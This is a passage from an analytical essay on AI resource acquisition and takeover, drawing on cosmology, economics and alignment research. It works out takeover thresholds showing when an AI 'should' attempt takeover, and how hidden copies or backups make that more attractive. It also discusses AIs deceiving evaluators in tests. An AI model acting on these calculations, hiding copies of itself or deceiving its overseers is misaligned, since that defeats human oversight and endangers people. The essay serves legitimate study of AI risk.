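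They conclude that a civilization has no reason to put off computing before it has taken control of all accessible matter and used up the order in it. They also find that a cooling sky gives it another reason to expand, because even lukewarm, inert matter becomes useful. A civilization can build insulated boxes from it, trap some of today's radiation inside, and use the temperature difference later. The two papers disagree about when to compute, but in both, a civilization that wants as much computing as possible takes the matter first.

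*On Eating the Sun* applies similar physics to AI. It cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a computer's maximum speed and memory are proportional to its total energy, most of which is locked up in its mass. With reversible computing, an AI could run such a machine without using up that energy quickly, so it would need energy mainly to build the machine rather than to run it. The Sun contains most of the mass within four light-years. The essay predicts that an AI far smarter than humans would turn at least half of the Sun into machines and fuel, probably within 10,000 years.

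Nobody knows how to build a machine that reaches Lloyd's limit, so the essay's timing is speculative. The essay's point about building material is sounder, because an AI still needs matter to compute with, however efficient its computing becomes. But it would need the Sun's mass only if its goal required that much computing.

### When efficiency raises the value of resources

We can state the disagreement more exactly. Suppose an AI has resources R and turns each unit into e units of something useful, such as proofs, paperclips or hours of simulated life. Its output is x = eR, and its utility is u(x), which rises with output. The marginal value of resources is

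e · u′(eR)

where u′ is the gain from one more unit of output. Efficiency affects this in two ways. Each extra unit of resources now produces more, which makes it more valuable. But the AI also has more output already, so it may care less about getting more. To see which effect is larger, we differentiate with respect to e:

u′(x) + x · u″(x) = u′(x) · [1 − η], where η = −x · u″(x)/u′(x)

The *elasticity* η is the percentage by which the value of one more unit of output falls when output rises by 1 percent. An AI that becomes more efficient gains more from each extra unit of resources than before if η is below 1, and less if η is above 1.

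Suppose the AI has one unit of resources and becomes ten times as efficient.

| Utility | Elasticity η | Marginal value of resources at e = 1 | Marginal value at e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| ln x (logarithmic) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − exp(−x) (levels off) | x | 0.37 | 0.00045 |

An AI with linear utility, which values the billionth paperclip as much as the first, has ten times as much reason to acquire a ton of steel once it can make ten times as many paperclips from it. With logarithmic utility, the increase in paperclips per ton and the drop in the value of each additional paperclip cancel exactly. With utility that levels off, another ton becomes almost worthless, since the AI already has nearly everything it could want.

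The last case also depends on where the AI starts. If it has only a hundredth of a unit of resources, the same tenfold improvement *raises* their marginal value from 0.99 to about 9. Marginal value peaks when output reaches 1, then falls. As an AI with modest goals and few resources improves, it may therefore gain more from expansion at first and less later. We could not rule out expansion because its goals were modest, or assume that it would keep expanding because it did so early on.

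The total amount of resources the AI would acquire also depends on η. Suppose that η is constant and that each unit has the same cost, including any risk. The AI keeps acquiring resources until the value of one more unit equals that cost, so the total is proportional to its efficiency e raised to the power (1 − η)/η. If η is 1/2, an AI that becomes ten times as efficient wants ten times the resources. If η is 2, it wants about a third as much as before, and if it becomes a million times as efficient, it wants a thousandth as much.

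That calculation keeps the cost of resources fixed, but an AI clever enough to get ten times as much out of a computer may also find cheaper ways of getting computers. If costs fall in proportion to the gain in efficiency, the exponent becomes (2 − η)/η, and the AI wants fewer resources only if η is above 2. With logarithmic utility, which was neutral before, it now wants ten times as many. So the argument for restraint holds only if the AI's interest in more output fades fast enough to outweigh both improvements. That depends on its goals, some of which may be fully met by a fairly modest amount of output.

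### Coal and data centers

Economists have known a version of this result since 1865, when William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*. Jevons argued that better engines and furnaces would use up Britain's coal faster, not make it last longer as many people hoped, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper power and iron. His example was the Scottish iron industry, which had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third of the earlier amount. Its total coal use still rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Economists now call this the Jevons effect.

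The Jevons effect doesn't happen with everything. A family that buys an efficient refrigerator doesn't usually buy three more, because most families need only one, whereas Scottish ironmasters could sell far more iron at a lower price. The effect depends on how strongly people respond when something becomes cheaper. In the model above, a buyer who faces a fixed price for resources wants about 1/η percent more output when the cost of output falls by 1 percent. The Jevons effect therefore occurs under the same condition as before, when η is below 1.

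AI has so far looked more like iron. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a sixth each year. After five years at that rate, developers would need less than a seven-thousandth as much. Yet the International Energy Agency found that data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, April 2026), and in November 2026 it projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable).

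These figures reflect human demand, since companies build data centers because customers pay for AI and because they hope to overtake their competitors. Today's AI systems are not buying electricity to pursue goals of their own. The figures show that total electricity use can grow rapidly even when efficiency improves enormously, though they don't show how much data centers would have used if algorithms had not improved. An AI that worked to earn as much money as possible for its owner would face the same incentives as the company that runs it today.

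### What if expansion is cheap?

Anyone who argues that advanced civilizations stay compact also has to explain why they would leave the rest of the universe alone if taking it required almost no resources. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out in detail the resources needed. In their plan, a civilization sends self-copying machines, like the von Neumann probes in Bostrom's argument, directly to other galaxies.

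The energy comes from a swarm of solar collectors made from the planet Mercury. Work starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on its surface. Each new batch of collectors powers more mining, and on the paper's assumptions this growth uses up all of Mercury in about 31 years. Each probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine, and most of its launch mass is the rocket that slows it down on arrival. With fusion rockets, each probe has a mass of 15 tons and travels at 80 percent of the speed of light. Launching two probes to each of about 760 million reachable galaxies would take roughly six hours of the swarm's energy output.

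With a 500-ton machine in place of the 30-gram one, the launches would take 11,400 years of that output, which is still short compared with the journey. Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions concern dust and rocket efficiency. Ten times as much large dust between the galaxies would make it hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. Nobody has built a machine remotely like the ones they describe, so the exact figures matter less than the general point that, with self-copying machines, expansion takes little effort after the first few steps.

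Ćirković's city-state paper had argued that interstellar expansion will probably always take a lot of resources. Armstrong and Sandberg disagree, partly because they count energy, materials and time, while Ćirković also counts wars over occupied sites and what a civilization could otherwise have done with the same resources. An early AI on Earth that tried to dismantle a planet could lose more to human resistance than it would use in fuel.

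Another reply is that expansion may never become necessary. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) suggests that no civilization may have the technology to use up its own planetary system, in which case none would feel pressure to move on. This would make sense if civilizations expanded only when they ran out of resources. But an agent with a use for more resources weighs the benefit of the next ton against the effort of getting it, and the easiest ton to get may be in another planetary system well before the home system is empty.

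Such an agent also has a deadline, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. According to *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018), all stars not bound by gravity to our local group of galaxies will be out of reach in about 100 billion years. The paper argues that a civilization seeking as much usable energy as possible would spread quickly, enclose stars in energy collectors, and use the energy to push the stars back toward home.

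Even a civilization that doesn't want more energy might expand. Armstrong and Sandberg object that theories of compact civilizations assume a "uniformity of motive". Expansion could begin with a single religious movement, persecuted minority or club of space enthusiasts that decides to leave. To stop them, the rest of the civilization would need to reach other stars first, perhaps with "police probes" that sat unused around most of them. Spreading out also protects a civilization from local disasters and from rivals who might otherwise take the same resources and use them as weapons.

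Some of these motives fit an AI poorly. An AI with a single stable goal has no dissidents to chase, unless its own copies start to disagree with it. It might stay small because distant copies could become rivals before it could correct them, given the light delay. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that direct launches need only about two generations of copies to reach every star, so the copies' goals have little opportunity to drift. Insurance and pre-emption apply to an AI as much as to a civilization. An AI with a network of police probes could dominate the universe while using almost no energy.

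### What if only a few expand?

Even if most advanced minds stay small, Olson (2015) argues in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* that those that expand will end up with essentially all the resources. Once a civilization can build self-copying spacecraft, he writes, it needs to make only one to expand. He lists an AI accident as one possible cause of such expansion, in which people switch on a self-improving system with a goal like "maximize performance" and it finds no reason to stop at the edge of its home world, solar system or galaxy.

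The same arithmetic applies on a small scale. Imagine 1,000 AIs with equal resources. A survey in the first year would correctly find that 999 of them have no interest in expanding, but the remaining one grows its resources by 10 percent a year. After about 73 years it has as much as all the others combined, and after another 73 it has about 99.9 percent of the total.

Steady exponential growth can't last, however. An expander moving outward at a constant speed fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so after about 30 years the volume grows by less than 10 percent a year. This slows the takeover of resources but doesn't help those who stay put, since their share keeps falling.

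The argument can be used to predict who ends up with the resources, but not what any particular AI will want. If there is only one AI, it has no competitors to outgrow. If there are many, at least one may become an expander even if each is unlikely to. For example, if 100 AIs each have an independent 1 percent chance of becoming an expander, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. Copies of the same model would probably not be independent, which makes it more likely that either none of them expands or many do.

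Olson's model also leaves out the most promising reply, which is Ćirković's suggestion that efficient city-states might hold back a would-be empire among their neighbors. The model assumes that non-expanding civilizations will not get in an expander's way. In the example, 999 AIs that acted together in the first year would have 999 times the expander's resources and could probably stop it. After 73 years, the expander would have as many resources as all of them combined. To act in time, they would have to notice the expansion early, agree on what to do, and keep forces that can reach well beyond their own territory.

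## Can an AI's goals be met with a small share of resources?

An AI with a satiable goal loses almost all interest in further output once it has enough. For example, a stamp collector who wants every stamp that Denmark issued in 1920 can complete the set and stop. A collector who wants as many stamps as possible has an insatiable goal and would always have reason to accept another free stamp.

Most people have both kinds of preference. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that a diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile canisters of oxygen. The desire for wealth is harder to satisfy, and someone who wants to improve the world may never run out of ways to do it.

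### Why an AI might always want more

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would ever be content enough to leave people alone. One of their three arguments is that a mind with many preferences will always want more if even one is insatiable. An AI might meet most of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant and still want the rest of the universe for the remaining one. The more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is to have an insatiable preference. If it had 50 preferences, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being insatiable, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one was.

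Another argument is that an AI can never be completely certain that it has achieved its goal, so it can always use more resources to become a little more certain. Finally, an AI that wants to protect something forever can always build more defenses, for example against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Both arguments apply even to very simple goals. An AI that cared only about painting one car red could use spare energy to check that the car was red and to stop anyone from painting it blue.

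Yudkowsky and Soares add that a satiable goal may still take a whole solar system or galaxy to satisfy. People could die simply because the AI's work would start on Earth. It might also see them as competitors, or fear that they will build a rival superintelligence. "Satiable" describes the shape of a utility function, not its scale. For example, the function 1 − exp(−x) reaches 99.995 percent of its maximum at x = 10, whether x counts servers or solar systems.

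### How strong is the pull?

The argument from a single insatiable preference is valid, because adding something that levels off to something that keeps rising gives a total that keeps rising. But it doesn't show how much the AI would gain. Suppose that an AI with x units of resources has the utility

u(x) = 0.999 · (1 − exp(−x)) + 0.001 · (x/1,000,000)

The satiable part, on the left, levels off after a few units. The open-ended part, on the right, rises forever, but very slowly.

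| Resources x | Satiable part | Open-ended part | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6315 | 0.000000001 | 0.6315 |
| 10 | 0.99895 | 0.00000001 | 0.99895 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99900 | 0.001 | 1.00000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.99900 | 1 | 1.99900 |

This AI is insatiable, since it always prefers more. Yet going from 10 units to a million adds only about 0.001 to its utility, while the first unit added about 600 times as much. If it had 10 units and could get the other 999,990 only by taking a 1 percent risk of losing everything, its expected loss would be about ten times its expected gain.

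The result changes if acquiring resources takes almost no effort or risk. Beyond about 21 units, most of the value of another unit comes from the open-ended part, which adds a billionth of a point per unit however much the AI already has. If the effort and risk of acquiring each unit reduce the AI's utility by a millionth of a point, it stops at about 14 units. If the reduction is two billionths, it stops at about 21. If it is a quarter of that, half a billionth, the AI takes everything within reach.

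The pull also depends on how much there is to take. With a billion units available, the open-ended part is worth as much as everything else the AI cares about, and with a trillion it is worth a thousand times as much. The pull stays weak only if the AI can't reach that much, or if the open-ended part eventually levels off too. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AIs to value resources according to 1 − exp(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly the function levels off. This is the satiable part of the example without the open-ended part. They want the function to have an upper limit because otherwise a large enough prize could make almost any gamble worthwhile.

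Even a weak preference can determine what an AI does once it has satisfied its other preferences. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Alex Mallen considers an AI with 90 percent of its motivation going to preferences that could be satisfied with few resources and 10 percent to ambitious, misaligned ones. Once the first group is satisfied, Mallen argues, the AI would be driven essentially by ambition alone, though it would be much more afraid of getting caught than a purely ambitious AI because it could lose what it already had.

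### Buying certainty

We can test the argument from uncertainty in the same way. Suppose an AI's utility is the probability it assigns to a certain car being red. The AI is already 99.9 percent sure, and each inspection halves the remaining doubt. The first inspection adds 0.0005 and the tenth adds about 0.000001. All the inspections together can't add more than 0.001.

Inspections can also do harm, a risk that Bostrom's example of the agent with 32 paperclips does not include. A robot might scratch the paint, or a growing fleet of robots might alarm people into switching the AI off. If each inspection carries a one-in-a-billion risk of ruining everything, the AI should stop after 19 inspections.

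The argument is stronger when the AI has more to be unsure about. An AI that wanted no blue cars anywhere in the galaxy would have to search the galaxy for them, and could learn a lot from the search. But more resources don't settle every kind of doubt. For example, more telescopes won't help an AI that is unsure whether a dark orange car counts as red.

### Buying safety

The argument from defense is harder to answer, because small risks add up over time. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that someone repaints the car. It then has a 99.99 percent chance of staying red for a century, so an AI that cares only about the next century can gain at most 0.0001 in utility from better defenses. Over a billion years, however, someone will almost certainly repaint it. To have a 99 percent chance of keeping it red for that long, the AI would have to cut the yearly risk to about one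 in 100 billion. Over that period, better defenses could raise the AI's utility from almost nothing to almost the maximum.

Defense need not require a large footprint, though. In *Instrumental Convergence*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI hiding copies of itself in places such as a solar-powered trailer in a desert. Such copies would use hardly any energy. Hiding is only an early step in their scenario, and the AI later builds its own infrastructure and permanently stops people from creating a rival superintelligence. They consider stopping a rival urgent because the AI doesn't control when people might build one. To do so, the AI would need control over other people's computers more than extra computers of its own. The argument from defense therefore supports a large impact more clearly than a large footprint.

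A utility function that levels off can make an AI more defensive. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its utility is 1 − exp(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. No quantity of blue paperclips can raise its utility above 1, but 2,000 red ones lower it to about minus 485 million. The AI would give up an almost certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Thornley and MacAskill argue that this need not lead to takeover, because such an AI values softening a catastrophe almost as much as preventing it, and a modest amount of resources may be enough to soften it. Their argument applies only if the AI expects to have those resources when the catastrophe comes.

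### Goals with limits in time or space

An AI that doesn't care about the distant future has little use for defenses that last a billion years. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of them, and so shouldn't spend the time acquiring resources to invest in better chess. Grace notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so developers may have little economic reason to train AIs with very long-term goals. She accepts that such goals might still arise on their own.

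Developers will probably want AIs to care about more than the next hour because, as Thornley and MacAskill point out, making scientific discoveries and running businesses seem to require an interest in what happens later. But a business plan might cover 20 years, and an AI with a 20-year horizon has no use for another galaxy because it couldn't get there in time. It could still have a use for every data center on Earth, since it could start using them immediately. A time limit on an AI's goals could therefore still leave it with a reason to take resources that people need.

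Discounting the future has a similar effect. An AI that discounts by 1 percent a year gives a benefit in 1,000 years about 1/23,000 of the weight of the same benefit today. If it values each year that the car stays red, eliminating the one-in-a-million yearly risk would add only about 0.01 percent to the total value, which is a small gain for any large effort today. But as Bostrom pointed out, the AI also discounts effort it can put off, so discounting doesn't rule out later expansion.

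A goal can also be limited in space. For example, an AI might care only about one server. Outside resources could still help it protect the server, but they can't raise its utility by more than the gap between its current utility and the maximum. If its utility is the probability that the server keeps running, and that probability is already 99.9 percent, everything else in the universe can add at most 0.001.

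These limits make an AI easier to deter, but they don't give it a reason to refuse resources it could get with almost no effort or risk. For an AI on Earth today, human resistance may be the biggest deterrent to expansion. If people lost the ability to resist and self-copying machines did the work, even a gain of a billionth could be enough to make expansion worthwhile.

### Does an AI have to chase every small gain?

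That conclusion depends on the AI being a maximizer, a system that takes every opportunity to raise its expected utility, however slightly. Grace doubts that an AI must be a maximizer to pursue goals. Perfect maximization would take an impossible amount of computation, so every real system falls short of it. She calls such systems *pseudo-agents* and imagines a range of them that begins with a thermostat. A cleverer thermostat might also open the windows. A system much further along the range keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire.

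Many useful systems might be much closer to the thermostat. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It reliably produces a tidy house without searching for strange new ways to tidy it. Likewise, an AI working to make Walmart profitable might forecast sales and make strategic plans, as a human manager would, without trying to control the world.

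Grace agrees with Omohundro that self-improving systems face some pressure to become more consistent, and so more like maximizers, but she points out that repairing one inconsistency may create another. She also sees economic pressure against maximizers. Employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximizers do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, their users have a reason to buy something else. Grace admits that this incentive is weaker when the damage falls on others.

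Her objection directly counters the argument from one insatiable preference. Many people would like more money but pass up most chances to earn it. An AI could similarly have an open-ended preference and act on it only occasionally.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system can be an agent even if it maximizes only approximately. A chess program that makes mistakes still prefers winning to losing. The paper adds that even a language model with no special training can pursue goals if a program puts them into its input before each action. This is consistent with Grace's view. She accepts that pseudo-agents can pursue goals and that some, including people, are already enough like maximizers to be alarming.

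The disagreement is about how large and obvious a gain must be before a system acts on it. A system that never searches for tiny gains is unlikely to cross the galaxy to check on a car, but it might still take over a data center if that were an obvious step in its task and nothing prevented it. Grace's objection works well against the argument from uncertainty, which depends on tiny gains, but it gives less reason to expect restraint from an AI that could easily take something useful. She calls the amount of goal-directedness needed to cause a disaster an empirical question.

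### Which goals does training produce?

Nobody can yet predict the goals of a trained AI in detail. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, lists several candidates, including the goals in the developers' written specification, the goals the developers intended, and distorted versions of either. For example, training might reward an AI for appearing honest instead of being honest. Any of these goals could be satiable or insatiable, depending on how much the AI values each further success.

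Mallen thinks that some unintended goals could be satisfied with very few resources. His main example is an AI that wants a high score from whatever grades its work, which a developer can grant with almost no resources. Mallen says that existing models have shown various signs of such motives. But satisfying the AI would mean giving up much more if it wants high scores as a route to long-term power, or wants to influence the models that do a company's most important work. Asking a model may not reveal which kind of motive it has. When Mallen tried to find out what Claude Opus 4.6 wanted, it generally denied having preferences of its own.

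A system given a limited goal won't necessarily limit its behavior. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to manage simple simulations for 100 steps. In one, the model had to keep a quantity near a target. In another, it had to gather two resources that became less valuable as they accumulated. The models often acted sensibly for tens of steps, then sometimes pushed a quantity far past its target or concentrated on one resource, even though this lowered their rewards. The researchers suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions. If so, the failure came from losing track of the goal, not from a hidden desire for more. Both models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

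In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) found a different failure in much simpler learning programs. Each program had to find its way through a small grid of rooms and also had three needs, such as a need to explore. Relieving the needs earned a total reward of at most 0.75 per attempt. On the main task, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs, only 2 of 80 did. The strategy that earned the most reward was still to finish the task after using the reset once or twice, but the programs failed to learn it. They acted almost at random and didn't try to gain power. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, every run succeeded at the task, but this was about three to nine times the penalty at which the best strategy would stop using the reset.

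Choices between gambles give more direct evidence about how much a model values additional resources. If each extra dollar is worth less to an agent than the last, it may prefer a guaranteed $40 to a coin flip for $100. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, but the strength of this aversion could change when the options were reordered or a clearly worse third option was added. The models were also choosing financial portfolios, which is little evidence of what they would want for themselves.

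Developers can also train models to have this attitude. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of an AI that values money according to the function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend, with α set at 0.01 per dollar. Such an AI takes $40 over the coin flip but prefers a 75 percent chance of $600 to a certain $5. They trained four open models to behave as if they had been given such a description. All four became more risk-averse, though the training affected the two Gemma models much more than the two Qwen models. One Gemma model became too cautious when the choices were close. Measures of wealth-seeking hardly changed, which suggests that a model can learn to avoid gambles without losing interest in wealth. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards.

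An AI trained to be satisfied with modest resources would have to stay satisfied when it could take far more. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. Thornley and MacAskill report that the risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly. The choices were hypothetical, however, and developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world. An AI with ambitious goals might also choose the certain payoff in every test so that its developers would deploy it. Thornley and MacAskill hope that AIs can learn risk aversion before they become capable of such deception, because risk aversion is fairly simple to learn, but they say they can only speculate about which would come first.

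## When is taking over worth its cost and risk?

An AI with a real chance of taking over would have to choose between what it can get by cooperating and a gamble on getting everything. Let C be the utility it expects from peaceful cooperation, T the utility of a successful takeover, and F the utility of a failed one, which may end in shutdown. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is pT + (1 − p)F. This is more than C only if

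p > (C − F)/(T − F)

The fraction on the right is the *takeover threshold*. The AI should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above the threshold and cooperate if it is below. For the chess program that considered stealing a fourth computer, the threshold was its chance of winning with three computers divided by its chance with four. That is 78/81, or about 96.3 percent.

### Three AIs with different thresholds

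Suppose that failure leaves an AI with nothing, so that F is 0 and the threshold is simply C/T.

A paperclip AI has linear utility, so it values 100 times the resources 100 times as highly. Cooperation gives it 1 percent of all resources, and taking over would give it all of them, so a takeover is worth attempting if the chance of success is above 1 percent. The AI should attempt one even if the odds are 50 to 1 against it.

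An AI with logarithmic utility values R units of resources at ln(1 + R). If it gets 1 percent of all resources by cooperating, or 10,000 of 1,000,000 units, its utility is 9.21 when it cooperates and 13.82 when it takes over. If a failed takeover leaves it with nothing, it gains by attempting one only when its chance of success is above about 67 percent.

A nearly satiable AI has the two-part utility function from the previous section, which almost levels off after a few units but keeps a very weak open-ended part. Owning 10 of the 1,000,000 units gives it a utility of 0.99895, and owning all of them would raise that to 1.00000. Its threshold is about 99.9 percent, even though it owns a thousandth as much as the logarithmic AI.

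These thresholds also depend on how much there is to win. If the world contained a trillion units instead of a million, the logarithmic AI's threshold would fall to 33 percent. The nearly satiable AI's would fall to 0.1 percent, because the open-ended part of its values would then far outweigh the rest. Such an AI might be eager to gamble for a galaxy even if it were very reluctant to gamble for a planet.

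The threshold also falls if the AI has little to lose. If developers would shut down an AI as soon as they found out what it wanted, cooperation might be worth no more to it than a failed takeover. C would then equal F, so the threshold would be zero and any chance of success would be worth taking.

### Damage, allies and backups

A war for control of the world would destroy some of what the winner hoped to get, which lowers T and raises the threshold. But if an AI has hidden copies of itself or money that would survive a failed attempt, F rises and the threshold falls.

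| | Paperclip AI | Logarithmic AI | Nearly satiable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage, and failure leaves nothing | 1% | 67% | 99.90% |
| The fight destroys half of all resources | 2% | 70% | 99.95% |
| The fight destroys 90% of all resources | 10% | 80% | 99.99% |
| No damage, and failure leaves the AI a tenth of its peaceful share | 0.9% | 33% | 99.7% |
| No damage, and failure leaves the AI half of its peaceful share | 0.5% | 13% | 86% |

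Damage has the largest proportional effect on the paperclip AI, but even if the fight would destroy 90 percent of the prize, the AI should still attempt a takeover with an 11 percent chance of success. If the fight would destroy more than 99 percent, it should not attempt a takeover even if it is certain to win, because it would end up with less than it has now.

For the AI, sharing the prize has the same effect as destroying part of it. If the AI needs nine allies with different goals and all ten split the prize equally, it gets a tenth, as in the third row.

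Backups affect the logarithmic AI the most. It values its first 1,000 units much more than the next 9,000, so once it is sure of keeping 1,000, its threshold drops by half.

### What has to be true before takeover makes sense

The rule assumes an AI that weighs up whether to take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what else this requires in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). The AI must be able to make plans, and its plans must drive its behavior. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan even if it doesn't choose its own words by predicting their effects. The AI must also be consistent enough to carry out tomorrow what it decides today, and it must consider takeover when it searches for plans. Someone getting a colleague a coffee doesn't usually consider conquering the world to make sure they succeed, and would reject the idea if they did.

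The AI also has to care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for it to take over and then use its power. If it has to deliver coffee within five minutes and can't take over that quickly, taking over won't help.

If all this holds, the choice depends on the AI's incentives. Carlsmith lists five factors, and four of them correspond to the quantities in the rule: how satisfied the AI would be without takeover (C), how much it values the world it would control (T), how much it dislikes failing (F) and how likely it is to succeed (p). The fifth, inhibition, is how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do to take over, such as lying or killing. We can subtract inhibition from T. If the paperclip AI values cooperation at 1 and takeover at 100, an inhibition of 90 raises the chance of success it needs from 1 percent to 10 percent. An inhibition above 99 rules out takeover even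 when success is certain.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky make it, depends heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, F hardly matters, and even a tiny advantage of T over C is enough to make takeover worth attempting. If there are many routes to power, an AI can probably find one that its inhibitions don't block. For example, an AI that refuses to kill people might find a way to cause deaths that doesn't fit its own definition of killing.

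Carlsmith says the calculation is much less clear without that premise. For example, an AI that would take over the world only to check that it had made a paperclip should not do so if there is a 1 percent chance of losing the paperclip.

An AI that could easily take over might still not want the result. Carlsmith compares this to someone who would like to rule a flourishing kingdom, but can take it only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. An AI may also have other goals that a takeover would interfere with. Someone who wanted to spend the week with their family and also to make one paperclip would probably not leave home for a month of hacking and construction just to be surer of the paperclip. Neither example applies to an AI so powerful that it could take the kingdom intact without leaving home, but assuming that much power makes the premise of an easy takeover even more demanding.

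Carlsmith concedes that his earlier report on power-seeking was weak on these points. For AIs that can't take over very easily, he now thinks there is no clean argument that they will seek power, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. The worked examples support this view. When the chance of success is close to 100 percent, we can expect an attempt without knowing much about the AI's goals, but at 30 percent, only the paperclip AI of the three should try. That result is not very reassuring if training produces something like the paperclip AI.

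One commenter on the essay doubts that misaligned AIs would value cooperation much, because their values would hardly overlap with ours and we could not convincingly promise them a share of the future. If this is right, C is close to F and the threshold is low. The objection is strong for an AI that wants a galaxy but much weaker for one that wants a server, which people could provide at once.

### Could trade beat an easy victory?

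The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, that an AI might do better by getting rich lawfully even if it could easily take over. It could campaign for the right to own what it earns, sell its labor, and, if it wanted paperclips, buy an enormous number of them. A violent takeover would mean a war, which would waste resources, might fail, and would give everyone who stood to lose a reason to fight back. Barnett doesn't assume that AIs will be weak or share our values. He expects many AIs with different goals, so a future war would probably have humans and AIs on both sides.

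Another commenter replied that these were just reasons to think takeover would be hard. Barnett answered that even small costs can exceed the benefits. As humans become weaker, they become easier to defeat, but there may also be less to gain by defeating them, so an AI could win easily and still end up worse off than if it had not tried.

Suppose the paperclip AI is certain to win a war that would destroy 5 percent of all resources, leaving it with 95 percent. It should keep the peace if it could get 97 percent by trade, but fight if it could get only 60 percent. In general, it should keep the peace only if the war would destroy more than everyone else would own in peacetime. Barnett's argument against an easy takeover is therefore strongest when the AI would end up with nearly everything anyway. If ownership were spread among many AIs, each would have more to gain from a war but a smaller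 chance of winning it.

The argument gives a reason to expect less violence, but not a small footprint. An AI that traded its way to 97 percent of the world's resources would use far more than one that seized a country and stopped there, and many people would consider that a kind of domination too. The other commenter similarly said that people should worry about lawful takeovers. In the commenter's examples, AIs might spread an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starve to support the robot economy, or get politicians to legalize heat pollution from factories that end up boiling the oceans. Barnett regards the second case as violent and unlawful, but concedes that his argument doesn't cover a peaceful, voluntary transfer of control.

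He also argues from history that if different values gave people a sufficient reason to seize each other's property, we would see far more violent takeovers than we do, and the rest of the world would already have disempowered him. This is good evidence against the general claim that agents with different values must fight. But most people are roughly equal in strength and live under laws that a stronger state enforces. The European conquest of the Americas is a closer parallel to an AI much more powerful than humans, and there the stronger side often took what it wanted.

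Trade can be better than war for an AI only if it expects to keep what it earns. Barnett's later essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people. These freedoms raise C in the decision rule. But an AI that has built up property and allies may have a better chance of winning a war and more left if it loses, so the policy reduces the danger only if C rises enough to make up for both.

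### Paying an AI to cooperate

Developers could also raise C directly by paying the AI. In their Forethought paper, Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If its utility is linear in resources, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. The AI might not believe such an offer, and if it did get half the universe, it would be well placed to seize the rest.

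Suppose the AI has the utility function they recommend, 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars, and sees only a 51 percent chance that people will pay as promised. An offer of about $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, this comes to roughly 10 cents a day. Even if the AI's utility leveled off 10,000 times more slowly, about $3.9 million would be enough, or some $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for a superintelligent worker.

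The AI's trust in the offer matters more than the amount. Its utility can't exceed 1, so if it thinks it has a 51 percent chance of being paid, the offer can't be worth more than 0.51 to it, however large the sum. Its threshold for attempting a takeover is therefore at most a 51 percent chance of success. If its chance rises to 55 percent, no amount of money will keep it peaceful unless people also make their promise more believable.

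Making the AI's utility level off even faster would cause a different problem. If the AI valued its first few dollars almost as much as any fortune, it would rather steal $10 with 99 percent certainty than wait for a large payment with 51 percent certainty. It could steal small sums habitually, even though it would have little interest in taking over the universe.

Developers would also have to give AIs these preferences reliably. In the high-stakes tests in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, the best training methods raised the share of safe "Cooperate" choices from 2 percent to about 70 percent, but the researchers say the effect is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

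### Satisfying cheap preferences

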